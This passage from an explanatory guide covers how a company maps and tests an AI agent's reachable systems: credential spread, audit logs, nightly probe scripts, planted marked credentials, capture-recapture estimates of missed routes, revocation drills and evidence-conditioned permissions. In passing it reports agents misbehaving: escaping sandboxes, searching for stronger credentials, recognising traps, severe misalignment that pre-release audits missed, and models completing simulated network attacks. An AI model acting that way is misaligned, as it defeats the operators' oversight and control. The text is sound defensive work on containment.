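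Credentials tend to spread because copying one is often the quickest way to get something working. An engineer who pastes the deployment key into a script to make a repair gives it to every person and program that can read the script. If a program prints the key in an error message, the key also ends up in the log and its backups. Revoking the key disables every copy, but until then each copy adds edges that belong on the map, and the person who made the copy is unlikely to tell the reviewer.

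Finally, a model can become skilled enough to use a path that earlier models could not. The UK AI Security Institute measures this with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, with the same computing budget, a model released in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and one released in February 2026 completed 9.8. In a separate evaluation in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

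A worst-case map would already include the path, because it doesn't depend on the model's skill. But the evidence about guards goes out of date. If last year's model spent a week failing to escape the sandbox, that is only weak evidence that this year's model would fail, even though nobody has changed the sandbox.

### Comparing the map with the records

The simplest test of a map is to compare it with a month of the agent's logs. Any system, destination or credential that appears in the logs but not on the map proves that the map is wrong. If something on the map doesn't appear in the logs, the agent didn't use that access during the month. The shop might be able to remove it, but the agent may still be able to use it next month. The logs can't prove that the map is complete, because the agent may also have unused access that the map leaves out.

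The logs have to connect each effect with whatever started it. If the pipeline's log lists only the pipeline as the source of a deletion, nobody can tell that a customer's ticket led to it. The shop could attach the ticket number to everything that results from the ticket, including the coding agent's proposals and the builds they trigger. OpenAI's minimum list of what to record includes the person or system that started the work, the agent, the task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the resulting effect.

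Researchers have long compared what software declares with what it does. An Android app could not use a permission it had not requested, so researchers looked for apps that requested too much. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, have the reverse problem. A skill's declaration does not restrict it, so the skill can reach far more than it lists. An earlier scan cited in the paper found that, of 1,218 listings, 127 collected environment variables, where programs often keep keys, and 52 reached credentials.

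Reading an agent's code can reveal paths that the agent has not yet used. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that a program called Agent Audit scanned six well-known open-source agent projects, produced 617 security findings, and rated 269 of them critical. Only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier, so a reviewer should treat most of the list as edges to check. The choice of scanner also matters, since two general-purpose scanners found none of the faults in how agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol.

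### Trying what should fail

The next test is to attempt the actions the map lists as impossible. An engineer runs a script inside the agent's environment to try to connect to the database, to a harmless web address the shop owns, and to the page where the supervisor changes accounts. A script is better than the agent's model here because the model might decline to attempt a connection, and the engineer could then wrongly conclude that the boundary had blocked it.

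One successful connection disproves the claim, but a failed one shows only that this route to this destination was closed at that moment. The shop should therefore run the script every night and after every change to the network, so that someone finds a wrong setting within a day. Running such a script before each evaluation would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's case.

Testing the agent's model for bad behaviour is less conclusive. Anthropic writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour in those incidents, but says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

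### Rehearsing the response

Testing the third premise requires rehearsing both revocation and restoration. According to OpenAI's guide, stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token working in another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

In a revocation drill, the shop starts a harmless job that uses the pipeline's key, revokes the key, and measures how long any access continues. If the key was already used to get a temporary one-hour token, the job may keep running for most of that hour. The drill should also include a queued refund, to test whether it still goes through after the agent has lost the right to request it.

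To rehearse restoration, the shop uses the latest backup to rebuild the database on a separate machine. The rehearsal should use only the accounts and backups that would survive the accident it is meant to test. If it depends on a key the agent could have used to delete the backups, it doesn't test recovery from that accident. A successful rehearsal measures how long recovery takes and how much work is lost. It doesn't show that recovery would go as well on a holiday, or after several systems had failed together.

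### Planting marked credentials

A marked credential looks like a real key but has no rights, and any attempt to use it sets off an alert. The shop can leave a different one in each place an agent might look, such as the build machine, an old script and the notes store. If somebody tries the key from the old script, the shop knows which file they read. An agent that searches for a stronger credential after an error might well try one of these keys.

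An alert is strong evidence that a path exists from that file to an attempted login, though an engineer tidying up old files can set one off by accident. The absence of an alert is weak evidence that there is no path, because the agent may have read the key and had no use for it, or recognised it as a trap. The shop can estimate T for this kind of event by having a colleague use one of the keys unannounced and timing how long it takes until someone acts.

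### Asking outsiders to redraw the map

People who built a system tend to overlook the same things in it, so a second team should draw its own map before seeing the first. Differences between the maps show where at least one of them is wrong. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the first team finds a routes, the second finds b, and c routes appear on both lists, the estimated total is

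N ≈ ab/c.

If one team finds 20 routes to serious effects and the other finds 15, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 25. Together they have listed 23, so about two are missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find. But both teams will find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate is therefore safer to use as a warning than as a count. If the lists shared only three routes, the estimate would be 100, and the shop should not rely on either map.

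### When to review again

OpenAI's guide tells companies to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a new execution environment. These are all changes to the agent, but a change elsewhere in the shop can also extend the refund agent's reach.

| What happens | What to recheck first |
|---|---|
| A tool offers a new action or destination | The tool's entry, and its combinations with the agent's other tools |
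| The shop or its supplier replaces the model | All evidence about the model's behaviour, and attempts to break out of the sandbox |
| Someone creates, copies or widens a credential | Where it works, and who and what can read it |
| An employee changes jobs | What she can now do after reading the agent's messages, and any assumptions she owned |
| A guard blocks a harmful attempt | The assumption that whoever made the attempt would not make it |
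| A test finds an unlisted path | Every safety claim that relied on its absence |

A new finding about a model can also be a reason to review the map, even if the model and its surroundings have not changed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It had previously required monitoring only for training and evaluations.

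After an incident, the safest course is to stop everything that relied on the failed assumption and restart it piece by piece. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each workload before letting it resume. A team that did this for every small change would get little work done, so it needs a way to tell which changes warrant it.

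### Rights that shrink when their evidence stops applying

Shajari proposes to link an agent's rights directly to the evidence that justified them. His system, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, separates two properties that reviewers often run together. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if the conditions under which someone gathered it still hold. An item of evidence e counts at time t only if

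Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. For example, the shop may have tested its refund agent on 300 English tickets. If it starts to sell in Germany, those results are as valid as before, but they don't apply to tickets in German.

The system works in six steps:

1. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's rights, which the system can never exceed.
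2. Each item of evidence lists the conditions it depends on.
3. When something changes, the software rechecks only the evidence that depends on it.
4. A claim such as "safe to trade without supervision" loses its support if the evidence for it no longer counts.
5. A policy translates the remaining claims into rights.
6. If the rights change, a version number goes up, and a gateway refuses any action that carries an older number.

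The last step covers actions approved before the change. If the agent's order is still queued under version 41 when version 42 reduces the agent's rights, the gateway rejects the order and the agent has to apply again.

Shajari tested this on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier permissions. These permissions changed even though the model, its tools and its credentials stayed the same.

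Other cases checked that the system reacts to the right things. Replacing the model reduced the agent's rights, while changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect. An order approved before the agent's rights were reduced never reached the broker. With the same evidence and market, a more tolerant policy set the limit at $5,000 and kept live trading, so the agent's rights depend on the policy someone chooses as well as on the evidence.

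These results show that the program follows its rules in one domain, in tests its author designed. They don't show that it would detect a real disturbance in a market, because the test supplied the information that conditions had changed. Shajari says that a change nobody observes leaves the old rights in force. His gateway also checks the version before it contacts the broker, so it can't stop an order if the rights change just after that check. To prevent this in the shop's case, the payment system would have to compare versions at the moment it pays.

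Recalculating the rights took about 3.6 millionths of a second, in a test that left out the network and the model. The harder part is probably recording what each item of evidence depends on, which Shajari did not measure. If the shop forgets to record that its 300 tests depend on the language of the tickets, opening the German store will not change the calculated rights. The shop therefore has to list every dependency, which is the same kind of problem as listing every path.

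Denying by default helps here too. Each piece of evidence can have an expiry date, after which the agent loses the rights that depend on it unless someone renews it. The result of the test that failed to read the deployment key might stay valid for 30 days or until somebody changes the pipeline, whichever comes first.
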